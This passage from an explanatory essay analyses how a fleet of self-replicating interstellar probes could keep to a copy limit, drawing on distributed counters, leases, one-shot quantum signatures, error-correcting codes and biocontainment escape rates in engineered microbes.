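- It refuses a request only if it will eventually grant at least M − W permits in all.

W is the waste the designers will accept. For probes, M would be N − 1. If W were 1 per cent of M, no probe would be refused unless the fleet would eventually receive at least 99 per cent of its permits. The first rule holds for the same reason as with shares. All M permits start at one place, called the root, and the controller only moves them around.

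Afek and colleagues place storage bins at set distances from the root along the network's tree of connections, instead of sending every request to the root as the simplest controller would. A request goes to a nearby bin. An empty bin refills from a larger "supervisor" bin, which may have to refill from its own supervisor, and so on back to the root.

Korman and Kutten's version has no fixed bins, and leaves permits along the path of each request instead. Roughly, it works like this. Suppose a request finds a package of eight permits eight links up the tree:

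1. The package moves to a point four links above the request and splits into two packages of four. One stays there.
2. The other moves to two links above and splits into two packages of two. One stays there.
3. The last package moves to one link above and splits again. One permit stays there and the other goes to the request.

Later requests from the same area can then find a permit close by. Since packages keep halving, no permit has to move many times.

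If *n* is the number of computers, sending every request to the root can take up to about *n* messages per request. The total for Afek and colleagues' controller grows no faster than

*n* × (log *n*)² × log(M/(W + 1)).

With M = 2^37 and logarithms to base 2, the last factor rises from about 1 if the makers let half of the permits go unused to 37 if they want every permit used (own calculation).

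Afek and colleagues' controller works only on a tree that grows by adding new end points, called leaves, each of which needs a permit. Most computer networks don't fit this restriction, because they also lose members and gain new ones in the middle. Replicating probes fit it well, at least until one breaks down, because each copy is a new leaf attached to its parent and no probe is inserted between the two. The distances that determine the bins therefore do not change.

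A controller measures distance in links, but for probes the distance in light-years matters more. A probe four links away may be 4,000 light-years away if the early daughters made long flights. The number of messages hardly matters, because with even halving no probe is more than 37 links from the first, and a request to the root would need few relays. The answer could still take 100,000 years to arrive. The makers would therefore have to place the bins by distance in light-years, so that a probe could request its next permit while still building the previous copy.

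Breakdowns remain the main weakness. In Korman and Kutten's protocol, a computer that leaves with permission first passes its stored permits to its parent, but a probe that breaks down suddenly cannot do this. Its permits are lost, and its descendants lose their usual route to the root. The fleet still receives no more than M permits, so the cap holds, but it may receive fewer than M − W.

### A daughter that goes silent

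When a daughter probe stops transmitting, its parent has the same choice as when a daughter is late. It can write off the daughter's share of the copy limit, which may waste the share, or reissue it, which may break the limit. Reissuing could break the limit if the daughter only has a broken transmitter and is still using its share to make copies.

O'Neil's rule for business deals matches Zhu and Wang's rule for payments. If a hurricane or revolution cuts off one side, the escrow officer returns the money only once it is clear that the other side, acting in good faith, could not have completed its part.

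The bounded counter lets data centres recover the remaining permission of a site that has failed permanently, but only if they know the failure is permanent and their shared table includes everything the site used before it stopped. A daughter probe 1,000 light-years away could build two copies while its last report is still travelling. If it then failed, recovering the full amount in the table would allow those two units of permission to be used twice.

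More messages cannot remove the doubt entirely. Computer scientists illustrate this with the Two Generals problem, in which two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy city will win only if they attack together. Their messengers must cross enemy ground and may be captured. The first general proposes a dawn attack but will not attack without knowing that the second agrees. The second sends an agreement but doesn't know whether it arrived, so the first must confirm it, and the same doubt then applies to the confirmation.

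No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan worked, and take the one with the fewest messages. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so the sender must attack either way. The other general must also attack either way, or the plan would fail whenever the last message was lost. The last message therefore makes no difference, and the plan would work without it, which contradicts the choice of the plan with the fewest messages.

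A parent probe reclaiming a share from its daughter faces the same problem if the share must change hands at a single moment, with neither a gap nor an overlap. The safe solution is to allow a gap. The daughter gives up the share, then tells the parent, repeating the message until it receives a reply. If the messages never arrive, neither probe can use the share, but the two never hold it at once. This works only if the daughter is still functioning and can receive the request.

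When a landed probe goes silent, a neighbour can send a scout to look at it, which a computer on a network cannot do for a silent peer. Freitas's finished factory is huge and stays in one place, and a scout that cannot copy itself could reach it from a neighbouring star in about 60 years. A wreck would confirm that the daughter was dead, but the parent would still need to find out how much of its share the daughter had already passed on. If the ship was lost between the stars, there may be nothing to find.

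Under a cumulative cap, the makers can avoid these risks by never reissuing a silent probe's share. They can't do this under a living cap, which depends on replacing dead probes. If 2^37 probes each last 5,000 years, about 27 million die every year, and replacing each one requires a judgement that it is really dead. If one replacement in a thousand is for a probe that still works, and both probes then have their own successors, the fleet would grow to about 1.22 times the cap over a million years, or 200 lifetimes (own calculation).

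### Shares that expire

The makers could put an expiry date on each share, after which the daughter and its descendants may not use it. This would be a lease, like those in some consensus protocols. Once the date had passed, the parent would reissue whatever remained, whether or not the daughter had answered.

The parent still has to know how much remains. The reservations that Preguiça and colleagues give their salespeople also expire, and the server guarantees a sale only if the device reports it before the expiry date. It can refuse a sale reported later. But a parent cannot cancel a probe that already exists, so it must assume that a silent daughter built as many copies as it could.

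Even under this assumption, the parent can recover part of the share if the makers know the fastest possible rate of copying. As with a fixed stopping date, a line that doubles at most once every 500 years can reach no more than 1,024 probes in 5,000 years. If the daughter landed with a share of 1,048,576 units and a 5,000-year lease, the parent can later reissue the other 1,047,552 units without having heard anything (own calculation).

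The parent could also achieve the same result without a lease, by giving the daughter only 1,024 units and sending more on request. Either way, the parent would lose at most 1,024 units if the daughter died, and a surviving daughter would have to contact its parent within 5,000 years, to renew the lease or to ask for more units. Under a cumulative cap, small shares with regular top-ups are the better choice because their safety doesn't depend on any clock.

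Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, warn that if the issuer's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the issuer may treat a lease as over while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only waste time. At a minimum, the designers must know how far the clocks can drift apart.

Relativity makes a travelling probe's clock run slow, so the probe could start an extra copy after its parent had reissued its share. At a tenth of the speed of light, the clock loses 0.5 per cent. It falls five years behind on a 1,000-year flight and 501 years behind on a 100,000-year flight, which covers 10,000 light-years (own calculation). The makers can correct for this because they know the planned speed, or they can start the lease at landing. Drift from unknown causes is harder to correct, so the parent must always wait for a further safety margin before reissuing a share.

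To keep a salesperson's fast clock from ending someone else's lease too soon, Shrira and colleagues' system treats a lease as over only when a message from the server carries a time later than the expiry date. A probe could likewise wait for a time signal from its parent's star before taking over a share. This would prevent an early takeover, but it would not stop the old holder from using the share late. The salespeople's server can reject changes based on outdated records, but it is too late to reject a probe once it has been built.

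Message travel time also uses up part of a lease. Gray and Cheriton subtract it, and an allowance for clock error, from the time the holder can use. They recommend leases of about ten seconds on a network where messages take a few milliseconds, so very little is lost. A renewal sent 1,000 light-years arrives 1,000 years into the new term. To keep the loss to one part in a thousand, the lease would have to last a million years (own calculation).

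Expiry dates may be more useful for a living cap if they apply to the probes themselves. Suppose every probe shuts down for good 4,000 years after it is built. Its successor can then start on a known date, without any report that the old probe has stopped. If each clock may be wrong by up to 1 per cent, the successor must wait about 80 extra years. But a probe that breaks down early leaves its place empty until the scheduled date. If one working probe in 5,000 fails each year, only about 69 per cent of the permitted places hold a working probe at any time (own calculation).

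## Shares that are duplicated

A duplicated share can push the fleet over the cap, unlike a lost share, which leaves it too small. A parent duplicates a share if it reissues the share of a daughter that has gone silent but still survives. Ordinary replication can also duplicate a share, because the parent copies its own memory, including its share, into the daughter. If the parent fails to divide the share, both probes end up with all of it.

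Error-correcting codes detect changes to a record, so they don't prevent exact duplication. Signatures have the same weakness. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) describes an electronic wallet that holds a balance signed by its issuer. The owner cannot alter the balance without invalidating the signature, but can keep an old copy and spend it again at a shop that has no contact with the issuer.

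### Missed deductions, twins and old backups

Suppose a probe with a share of 1,024 units gives 512 to its daughter. If it writes 512 into the daughter's memory but loses power before lowering its own share, it restarts with 1,024, and the two probes hold 1,536 units between them. The makers can largely prevent this by having the parent lower its own share first. A power cut between the two steps then loses 512 units instead of creating them. The parent must not restore those units when it restarts, because it may have no record of whether it had already written the daughter's share.

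A parent can also deduct the daughter's share correctly and still duplicate it. The parent might keep a complete image of the daughter's memory, including the 512 units, until the daughter passes its tests. If the daughter seems to fail, the parent builds another from the same image. If both daughters turn out to work, the total is again 1,536 units.

Restoring an old backup can do more damage. A probe that must survive thousands of years of radiation needs spare copies of its memory for repairs. Suppose it saves a backup when its share is 1,024 units, then hands off 512, 256 and 128, and keeps 128. If it later restores the backup, its share returns to 1,024, which is too high by the 896 units it has handed off since the backup. Each further restoration can repeat the error. If the first probe restored its launch memory after its last hand-off, the shares in the fleet would add up to 2N −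 1.

If the backups omitted the share, radiation could destroy the only record of it. The probe therefore needs several copies of its share and has to update all of them at every hand-off.

### How far the fleet exceeds the cap

Let *d* be the probability that a hand-off produces twins, each with the full share meant for one daughter. Under even halving, half of the permission stays with the parent. The other half goes to the daughter, and the chance of twins multiplies it by 1 + *d* on average. Each round therefore multiplies the total permission by 1/2 + (1 + *d*)/2, or 1 + *d*/2. After 37 rounds, the expected number of probes is

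N × (1 + *d*/2)^37.

The table compares this with the rule under which the first probe builds all the others and gives each a single unit (own calculation).

| Chance of twins at each hand-off (*d*) | Average excess, even halves | Average excess, single units |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.5 million | 137,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 billion | 137 million |
| 1% | 28 billion, or 20% of the cap | 1.4 billion |
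| 10% | 698 billion, for a fleet of six times the cap | 14 billion |

Missed deductions give almost the same totals when *d* is small, and so do backups that are one hand-off old. Older backups give larger totals.

The difference between the columns comes from how often each unit of permission moves. Every hand-off multiplies a travelling unit by 1 + *d* on average. A single unit from the first probe moves only once, so the excess is about *d* × N, while under even halving a unit moves 18.5 times on average. If each parent passes on all but one unit, the last unit moves N − 1 times, and the expected total is

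1 + (1 + *d*) + (1 + *d*)² + … + (1 + *d*)^(N−1) = ((1 + *d*)^N − 1)/*d*.

With a cap of only 1,000 probes and a 1 per cent chance of twins, the total comes to about 2.1 million probes. With the full cap of 2^37 and a one-in-a-million chance, the total has nearly 60,000 digits, so the fleet would run out of raw material before reaching it (own calculation).

An exact cap is hard to keep under any division rule, because every rule needs N − 1 hand-offs to build the full fleet and one pair of twins is enough to exceed the cap. The chance of completing all the hand-offs without an error is about e^(−*d*N), where *d* is the error rate per hand-off. If *d* is 1/N, or about 7 × 10^−12, that chance is 37 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, the makers would need an error rate below one in 14 trillion hand-offs (own calculation). Lost shares may leave room under the cap for a few twins, but the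 makers cannot count on the two kinds of error cancelling out.

A cap that allows an excess of 1 per cent is much easier to keep. Under even halving, every round adds the same amount to the average excess, because the number of hand-offs doubles as the shares halve. With *d* at one in a million, that amount is about 69,000 probes. In the first round, it comes from a one-in-a-million chance of adding half the cap, and in the last round from about 69,000 separate errors of one unit each. More than half of the average excess of 2.5 million comes from the first 20 rounds, in which a fleet should suffer only about one error in total. A typical fleet would therefore have fewer extra probes, about 1.3 million (own calculation).

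Only the shares handed off in the first six rounds are larger than 1 per cent of the cap. Those rounds contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 hand-offs. With *d* at one in a million, the chance that any of them produces twins is about one in 16,000, and a breach above 1 per cent from later hand-offs alone is far less likely. (Above an error rate of about 0.06 per cent, the small later errors would add 1 per cent by themselves.)

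The first 63 hand-offs therefore deserve the most protection. They take place within 3,000 years of the start of copying, while the fleet has at most 64 probes, so the makers can take precautions that would be impractical later. For example, a parent 100 light-years from home could wait 200 years for the makers to check its new share before launching the daughter.

### Repeated messages

Small starting shares with regular top-ups would limit the harm from twins, because a duplicated share of 1,024 units adds at most 1,024 probes. But the daughter may add the same top-up twice if its parent receives no acknowledgement and resends the message. Numbering the units prevents this only if the daughter remembers every block it has received, including those it has since handed on.

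Almeida and Baquero (2017), in *Scalable eventually consistent counters over unreliable networks*, solve a similar problem for computers that count events such as advertisement views. If a request to add to a count gets no answer, the sender can't safely repeat it, since the receiver may already have carried it out. Their method, Handoff Counters, moves an amount reliably even if the network loses, repeats or reorders messages. Each computer has two "clocks", which are really counters of its past transfers, one for sending and one for receiving. In their example, a computer transfers a count of 9 to another that already has 1,021:

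1. The sender reports that it has something to transfer. The receiver opens a slot, labels it with the sender's sending clock and its own receiving clock, and advances its own clock.
2. The receiver reports the slot. If the label still matches the sender's clock, the sender moves the 9 into a token with the same label, sets its own count to zero and advances its clock.
3. The sender transmits the token. The receiver adds the 9, which makes 1,030, and deletes the slot.
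4. The receiver reports again. The sender sees that the slot has gone and deletes the token.

If the token arrives a second time, no slot matches it. A late copy of the sender's first report may open a new slot, but no token will ever match it. Almeida and Baquero prove that a receiver can accept each token at most once. They also tested the method in random runs of 100 million steps. Replaying old messages out of order exposed several subtle bugs in earlier versions.

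The units arrive with the third message. The three messages take about 19 years between neighbouring stars 6.3 light-years apart, and 3,000 years between stars 1,000 light-years apart (own calculation).

The proof requires each machine to have a unique identity and memory that survives a crash unchanged. Almeida and Baquero warn that a machine can break the guarantee if it answers a message and then crashes before saving its new state, so they suggest saving before answering. They leave permanent failures to other methods.

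A probe that builds its own daughters might meet neither requirement. Twins have the same identity, the same clocks and the same open slot, so both could accept the same token sent by radio. A probe that restores an old backup may reopen a slot it has already filled. Handoff Counters would therefore protect a fleet from repeated messages, but not from twins or old backups.

### Counters that only go up

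A chip with a counter that nobody can turn back makes old backups harmless. Sarmenta and colleagues describe how this works for the electronic wallet. To change the balance, the shop's device first raises the counter on the owner's chip, then signs the new balance together with the new reading. The next shop rejects an old balance because its reading is out of date. They point out that an offline system cannot prevent this fraud unless the owner's device contains a trusted part.

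A probe could store the counter's reading with its share in the same way. If it restored an old backup, the stored reading would not match the counter, and the probe would have to treat the share as void. The share would be lost unless an up-to-date copy survived elsewhere, but the cap would hold. Ellery's tail of removable memory cells offers similar protection, because restoring a backup does not replace the cells a parent has removed.

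Sarmenta and colleagues also designed a hardware version of the share rule, which would let people lend media files without multiplying them. It uses a security chip then becoming standard in personal computers, with some added functions. Each file has a limit *n* and works only while the chip's counter is no higher than *n*. To pass *k* uses from chip A to chip B, chip A must first raise its counter by *k*. If the result is within the limit, chip A issues a version of the file with a limit of *k*, encrypted so that only chip B can open it.

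For a probe with a share of 16, the counter could start at 1 to count the probe itself. Hand-offs of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would raise it to 9, 13, 15 and 16, after which the chip would issue no more. The chip raises its counter before it issues anything, so deductions cannot be missed. Twins with different chips could not both open the same share, so one would have no permission to copy itself. Each such accident would add one probe to the fleet instead of a whole line of descendants. With *d* at one in a million, the average excess would fall from 2.5 million probes to about 137,000 (own calculation).

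All this depends on chip B being genuine. Sarmenta and colleagues suggest storing a trusted certifier's public key with the file, so that chip A can check chip B's certificate. On Earth, the chip's manufacturer could issue that certificate. Among probes, the parent makes the daughter's chip and would also have to certify it. If the parent's factory put the same secret key into two chips, both could open the same share, so the duplication problem would have moved from the probe's memory to its chip factory.

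The makers could send finished chips with the first probe so that the largest shares would not depend on that factory. Equipping the first probe and every daughter that receives more than a millionth of the cap would take 2^19 (524,288) chips, which would weigh about half a tonne at one gram each. No single pair of twins could then add more than 131,072 probes (own calculation). The first probe's counter would have to keep its reading for 18,500 years but would be used for only 37 hand-offs in that time.

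### Parts that a probe cannot make

The makers could use Marinko's limited stock of essential parts as physical tokens, one for each probe they allow. A memory error can't duplicate an object, so this would protect against missed deductions, twins and old backups.

Weight is the main difficulty. At one gram each, 2^37 tokens would weigh 137,000 tonnes, about 310 times as much as the machinery that Freitas's probe sets down on a moon. At one milligram each, they would weigh 137 tonnes, nearly a third as much as that machinery (own calculation). Parents also could not radio tokens to a daughter after it landed, so every lost ship would take its whole supply with it.

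Physical tokens don't require precision from the parent's factory, but they work only if the factory can't make the part or run without it. Computer security uses a related approach called physically unclonable functions, which are objects whose internal structure is too irregular to reproduce in practice. Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues (2026) note in *Practical quantum tokens* that these objects are secure only while nobody knows that structure, so someone could in theory break their security. A probe has no motive to forge a token, but if the token only opens an electronic lock, the parent also builds that lock and could build one that opens without the token. A part that does essential work in the factory would be safer.

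### Quantum keys

Under the no-cloning theorem, no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state. The physicist Stephen Wiesner used this idea to propose banknotes that nobody could forge. But a bank that knows how it prepared a state can prepare it again. A probe would have to prepare its own states, so it could duplicate them in the same way.

*One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (Amos, Georgiou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a type of digital signature whose secret key cannot be copied, even by its maker. The secret key is a quantum state, and the public key is an ordinary string of bits. A measurement during the key's creation sets the public key at random, so repeating the procedure gives a different pair of keys. Signing a message requires another measurement, which destroys the secret key. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution*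 (2024) contrasts one-shot signatures with tokenized signatures, whose issuer may still be able to sign a second message under the same public key.

Amos and colleagues use one-shot signatures to build "budget signatures", which follow the share rule almost exactly. A key with a budget B can pass it to two new keys with budgets B₀ and B₁, as long as B₀ + B₁ ≤ B. A probe with a share of *n* could use them as follows:

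1. The daughter creates a key pair and sends the parent its public key.
2. The parent creates a new key pair for itself.
3. The parent uses its old key to sign a statement that gives *k* units to the daughter's public key and *n* − *k* to its own new one. Signing destroys the old key.
4. Before allowing a copy, a probe checks the chain of signed statements back to the first probe, and checks that no division gave away more than it had.

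If shares were always split evenly, the longest chain would have 37 signatures. The parent could not keep its old share, because the key that controlled that share would no longer exist. A twin would create a different key pair, to which the parent had assigned no share. A backup could not contain a copy of the quantum key, so restoring the backup would not restore the power to spend the share. The messages are ordinary data, so parent and daughter could exchange them by radio.

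The theory has recently become firmer. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues report that the 2020 paper had a critical flaw in its security proof and gave no explicit construction for one of the main components. Omri Shmueli and Mark Zhandry fixed both problems in 2025. Muraleedharan and colleagues have now designed quantum circuits for making keys and signing with them, complete except for one essential layer, obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can extract its secrets. Known obfuscation methods that would resist quantum computers are still impractical. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025), by another group, reduces the storage requirement so that the number of quantum bits in a key grows only in proportion to the level of security, although the proof treats part of the scheme as an ideal black box.

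Storage time is a harder problem for probes. Kukharchyk and colleagues call quantum memory a key unsolved challenge and report a record of 18 hours for preserving a quantum state. A probe that hands off a share every 500 years would need to preserve its key about 240,000 times as long (own calculation). Error correction might extend the storage time, but its equipment would have to run for centuries without a serious interruption. Any key that decayed would become a lost share, so poor memory would shrink the fleet but not let it exceed the cap.

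Every probe would also have to build a working quantum computer, and nobody yet knows how a probe could make even ordinary computer chips. But the signatures have a practical advantage over trusted chips, because the parent does not have to vouch for the secrecy of anything inside the daughter's hardware. Muraleedharan and colleagues point out that ordinary data cannot enforce single use by itself. That would require global consensus or a trusted public noticeboard, and either would involve long delays for a fleet spread across the Galaxy.

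### Money for traders who are out of contact

The physicist Adrian Kent designed a form of money for traders who face the same delays. *S-money* (Kent, 2018) starts with a bank that issues a secret string of digits as a token. A customer with agents in several places can copy the string and present it at two branches that are too far apart to warn each other in time. The branches could check with each other before paying, but Kent notes that the wait would be unacceptable for fast trading on Earth, and even more so for interstellar markets.

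In the simplest solution, the token must follow a declared path. At each location, the customer tells the bank's local agent where the token will be valid next, and that agent informs the agent there. An agent accepts the token only after receiving confirmation of every step since the token was issued. Two branches that are out of contact cannot both receive a valid set of confirmations, because each step names only one destination.

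The more general scheme lets events in many places determine where the token becomes valid. The customer's agents make statements to the bank's agents, who relay them to one another. The token is valid at a given place and time only if the statements received there also guarantee that it isn't valid anywhere out of contact. In one of Kent's examples, every branch reports a local price, and the token becomes valid at the branch with the highest price once all the reports have had time to arrive. If two branches tie for the highest price, the token isn't valid anywhere.

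Two probes 1,000 light-years apart could assign their last permitted copy by comparing ore supplies. Both would report their supply in the year 5000, and the one with more would build when the reports arrived in the year 6000. This would take 1,000 years, rather than the 2,000 needed for a question and a reply. But neither probe could build the copy during that time, so prompt copying would still require a divided budget. If one report never arrived, the probe waiting for it could not rule out a competing claim and would have to leave the copy unbuilt.

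Jiang, Kent and colleagues (2024) tested a quantum version in China, described in *Experimental practical quantum tokens with transaction time advantage*. The customer measures the quantum states as soon as they arrive and stores the results as ordinary bits, so the scheme needs no quantum memory. Between two sites 51.6 kilometres apart, the bank's agents approved a token in 304 microseconds, about 40 microseconds less than cross-checking would have taken with signals travelling in a straight line at the speed of light. The chance of getting both branches to accept the same token was below one in 180 million.

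Probes would gain little from the quantum part, which hides where the customer plans to spend the token. Jiang and colleagues note that ordinary data can prevent forgery and allow immediate approval if the customer announces in advance where the token will be spent. A parent probe does much the same when it assigns a numbered block of units to one daughter.

S-money also assumes honest inspectors. Kent gives the bank a trusted agent at every point in the network, and *Flexible quantum tokens in spacetime* (2019) specifies that the bank and the customer occupy separate secure sites. At a newly reached star, the only inspectors available to check a probe are machines that it or another probe has built. If one parent built both the daughter and its inspector, the same copying fault could affect both. Inspectors from a different line of descent would be more independent, but they would have to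 reach the star too.

One part of the declared-path scheme needs no inspectors. The parent could write the destination star's name into each daughter's share, and a daughter that landed anywhere else would not be allowed to copy itself. Twins built from the same memory image would both carry the same star's name. If the parent sent one of them elsewhere, its share would be void, and if both went to the named star, the later arrival could find the earlier one already there. The daughter would only need to recognise where it was, which it must do anyway to navigate. But the rule would not catch a missed deduction or an old backup, because the parent could assign the extra units to a new star and write that star's name in the share.

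## Corrupted shares and probes that ignore the limit

A probe can exceed its allowance even if nobody has duplicated its share. Radiation may change the number in its memory, or a fault may stop the probe from checking that number. Error-correcting codes can make changes to the number extremely rare, but they don't stop a probe that copies itself regardless of the number.

### One flipped bit

Suppose the makers store Ellery's generation counter as a six-bit binary number instead of a tail of physical cells. The effect of a radiation error then depends on which bit it flips. A probe whose counter reads 5 (000101) may lead to 2^5, or 32, probes. If radiation flips the leftmost bit, the counter reads 37 (100101), and the probe regains the whole budget of 2^37, or about 137 billion, probes (own calculation).

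| Flipped bit | New reading | New share |
|---|---|---|
| 1s | 4 | 16 |
| 2s | 7 | 128 |
| 4s | 1 | 2 |
| 8s | 13 | 8,192 |
| 16s | 21 | 2,097,152 |
| 32s | 37 | 137,438,953,472 |

After 32 rounds of even halving, there are 4.3 billion probes, each with a counter reading of 5. If the counter's leftmost bit flipped in one probe per billion, about four probes would regain the full budget, and the fleet could grow to roughly five times the cap (own calculation).

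If a share is instead written out in full as a 38-bit binary number, many errors would be small, because half of the bits stand for 262,144 or less. For a probe with a share of 32, a flip in the lowest bit adds one probe and a flip in the highest adds 137 billion. But the full number is more dangerous than the counter once the fleet is complete and each probe's share is 1. A single flip can then raise a counter from 0 to 32 at most, which permits 4.3 billion probes, while a flip in the top bit of the full number restores the entire budget.

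The makers could prevent the largest jumps by giving each probe only as many bits as its share needs and having parents disable bits as their shares shrink. In a six-bit memory, one flip can add at most 16 to a share of 32. Using one physical token per copy would be even safer, because losing or gaining a token changes the total by one, but 137 billion tokens would be heavy.

### Codes that repair errors

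The readings 5 and 37 are easy to confuse because both are valid and they differ in a single bit. An error-correcting code adds bits so that valid patterns differ in several places. The code's Hamming distance, *d*, is the smallest number of places in which two valid patterns differ. After *e* flips, a damaged pattern is still closer to the original than to any other valid pattern, provided that 2*e* + 1 is no more than *d*.

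The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. Its distance is 3, so it repairs one flip, but it triples the memory. A Hamming code also repairs one flip and adds only four bits to a six-bit counter, for a total of ten bits instead of eighteen. Reed–Solomon codes work on groups of bits, which suits damage that hits several neighbouring bits at once. Ellery and Eiben describe a standard for spacecraft that nests one code inside another. The Reed–Solomon layer has 255 groups, 223 of them for data, and can repair up to 16 damaged groups, wherever they fall. They suggest majority voting for critical functions such as a generation counter, and five copies of the probe's instructions, just as the Space Shuttle carried five computers.

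Ellery and Eiben also give target error rates. The last column of the table applies these rates to a 38-bit share that parents write once for each of 2^37 probes (own calculation).

| Errors per bit | Ellery and Eiben's description | Average number of errors in the fleet's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | Typical of spacecraft communications | 5.2 million |
| 10^−9 | Routinely achievable in space systems | 5,200 |
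| 10^−15 | Desirable | 0.005 |

The error rate of 10^−15 was chosen for a lunar fleet of up to a million machines, but it would also be low enough for the shares of a galactic fleet. By comparison, human cells make about one error per 100 million DNA bases copied.

The shares must also survive in storage. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and each probe compares its copies once a year and repairs any that disagree with the majority. Over 5,000 years, a full fleet would suffer an average of about 78,000 uncorrected errors with three copies of each share, 0.26 with five, and about 0.000001 with seven (own calculation). Ordinary computers do something similar. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that their main memory leaks charge, so they rewrite every bit thousands of times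 per second, yet uncorrected errors are negligible.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently and that the circuit comparing them works. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) cites a study of one type of reprogrammable chip, in which up to 13 per cent of radiation upsets could get past triple voting. The essay also explains John von Neumann's solution of building the voting circuits from redundant parts too. This works if the basic parts fail rarely enough, because each added level of voting then reduces the error rate faster than the last.

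A parent can also sign the daughter's share. If one of the share's bits later flips, the signature no longer matches and the daughter must treat the share as void. An error that might have added billions of probes then wastes one share, or nothing if the daughter has an undamaged copy. Signing does not prevent exact duplication.

### Probes that do not obey their shares

All these methods assume that a probe reads its share and acts on the result. No way of encoding the share can prevent a rule failure, in which the probe stops doing so. A damaged circuit might report that copying is always allowed, or a changed instruction might skip the check. If the fault lies in the instructions or in the tools that build new probes, the descendants inherit it.

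This danger worried Sagan and Newman. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Tipler conceded it but answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions on faulty copying. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) likewise expects designed probes to be protected against harmful mutations as well as living things are, and possibly better.

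As with duplicated shares, a galactic fleet must keep the rate of rule failures below about 7 × 10^−14, or one in 14 trillion builds, for the risk of even one failure in N builds to stay below 1 per cent (own calculation).

A late duplication adds only a few probes, but a rule failure can add any number, however late it occurs. Half of all builds take place in the last of the 37 rounds, so extra protection for the first 63 hand-offs, which works well against duplication, would barely reduce the risk of a rule failure.

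The risk also continues after the fleet is complete, because an idle probe may develop a fault and start copying again. If 2^37 probes each last 5,000 years, keeping the total risk below 1 per cent requires a failure rate below 1.5 × 10^−17 per probe per year (own calculation). The makers could avoid most of this risk by having each probe dismantle its shipbuilding machinery when its share falls to 1.

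### Escape rates in engineered microbes

Nobody has measured rule failures in probes, but biologists have measured something comparable in microbes. They engineer the microbes to die or stop growing without a chemical that the laboratory supplies, then count the "escapers" that grow without it. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* puts the number of bacteria in two litres of culture at 100 billion, not far below the cap on probes (the density it gives works out at 200 billion). A US guideline recommends fewer than one escaper per 100 million cells, which would still allow up to 1,000 among 100 billion.

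Many single safeguards do not meet this guideline. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* reports 1.4 escape mutations per 100,000 cell divisions. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports escape rates of about 2 to 29 per million cells for 18 strains of bacteria, although most of these were at the test's detection limit. Gallagher, Patel and colleagues (2015) reduced escape much further by combining safeguards in the gut bacterium *E. coli* (*Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments*). The last column applies these rates to 2^37 builds (own calculation).

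| Safeguard | Escape rate | Average number of rule failures |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on an unnatural amino acid | 1.4 × 10^−5 | 1.9 million |
| One regulated essential gene | About 10^−6 | 137,000 |
| Three layers | Below 5 × 10^−10 | Below 69 |
| Four layers | Below 1.3 × 10^−12 | Below 0.18 |

For the four-layer strain, Gallagher and colleagues put about 790 billion cells in a flask without the chemicals and found no survivors after two weeks. The upper bound this sets on the survival rate is still about 18 times too high for the probe fleet. The comparison is rough, because only the first row gives failures per division, while the others give survivors in a test, and because engineers can copy digital instructions far more accurately than cells copy DNA. The experiments are more useful as evidence of how safeguards fail.

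### Safeguards that fail one at a time

Two safeguards look far stronger than one if both must fail before a forbidden copy can be made. If each fails in one build in ten million, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same build is 10^−14. The whole fleet would then have only a 0.14 per cent chance of a rule failure.

However, a probe with one broken safeguard still obeys the limit and passes the fault to its descendants, any of which may then lose the other. In an evenly halved fleet, this raises the chance of a rule failure to about 3 per cent (own calculation). Parent probes should therefore test each safeguard separately in every new probe and scrap any probe with even one fault.

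Gallagher and colleagues saw signs of such a sequence. One of their three-layer strains probably had no escapers when they put it in a flask without the chemicals, but escapers appeared after 72 hours. They suggest that cells that could survive without growing had time to defeat the safeguards one after another. When one layer was an enzyme that cut up the cell's DNA, no cells survived long enough to do this, and no escapers appeared during the four-day test. This supports dismantling a probe's factory instead of just switching it off.

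Some of the escapers also had a mutation in a DNA repair gene. Similarly, a probe with damaged error correction would be more likely to acquire further faults and pass them on.

Safeguards can also fail together if they share a part. Gallagher and colleagues' first attempt at adding a second layer gave no improvement, because one protein controlled both layers and a single mutation disabled it. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* warns that multiplying the failure rates of layers that share a part severely underestimates the risk. Two safeguards in a probe might depend on the same power supply, clock or section of code. Similarly, *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes a probe whose ability to recognise its own kind is coupled to its search for resources, so one mutation may affect both.

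Separate copies of a safeguard may not stay independent. *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies* (Lamb, Rosenbach and colleagues, 2025) describes yeast given a toxin gene that switched on when the cells ran out of camphor. Strains with two sets of chromosomes had a copy of the switch on each set. When cells that survived without camphor had a mutation in the switch, it was in both copies. Lamb and colleagues think the cells most likely used the faulty copy as a template and overwrote the good one. A probe that repairs its memory from a single master copy could also overwrite good copies with a faulty one, which is a good reason to use majority votes.

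### When selection begins

As long as every probe keeps to its share, a line that copies faster uses up its share sooner but does not grow larger. Once a line ignores the limit, its size depends on how quickly and reliably it copies. A single such probe, doubling every 500 years, would equal the completed fleet of 2^37 after 18,500 years if it had enough material. A further fault that sped up copying, perhaps by skipping inspections, would then spread faster than the original one. Natural selection would therefore favour the probes that are hardest to stop.

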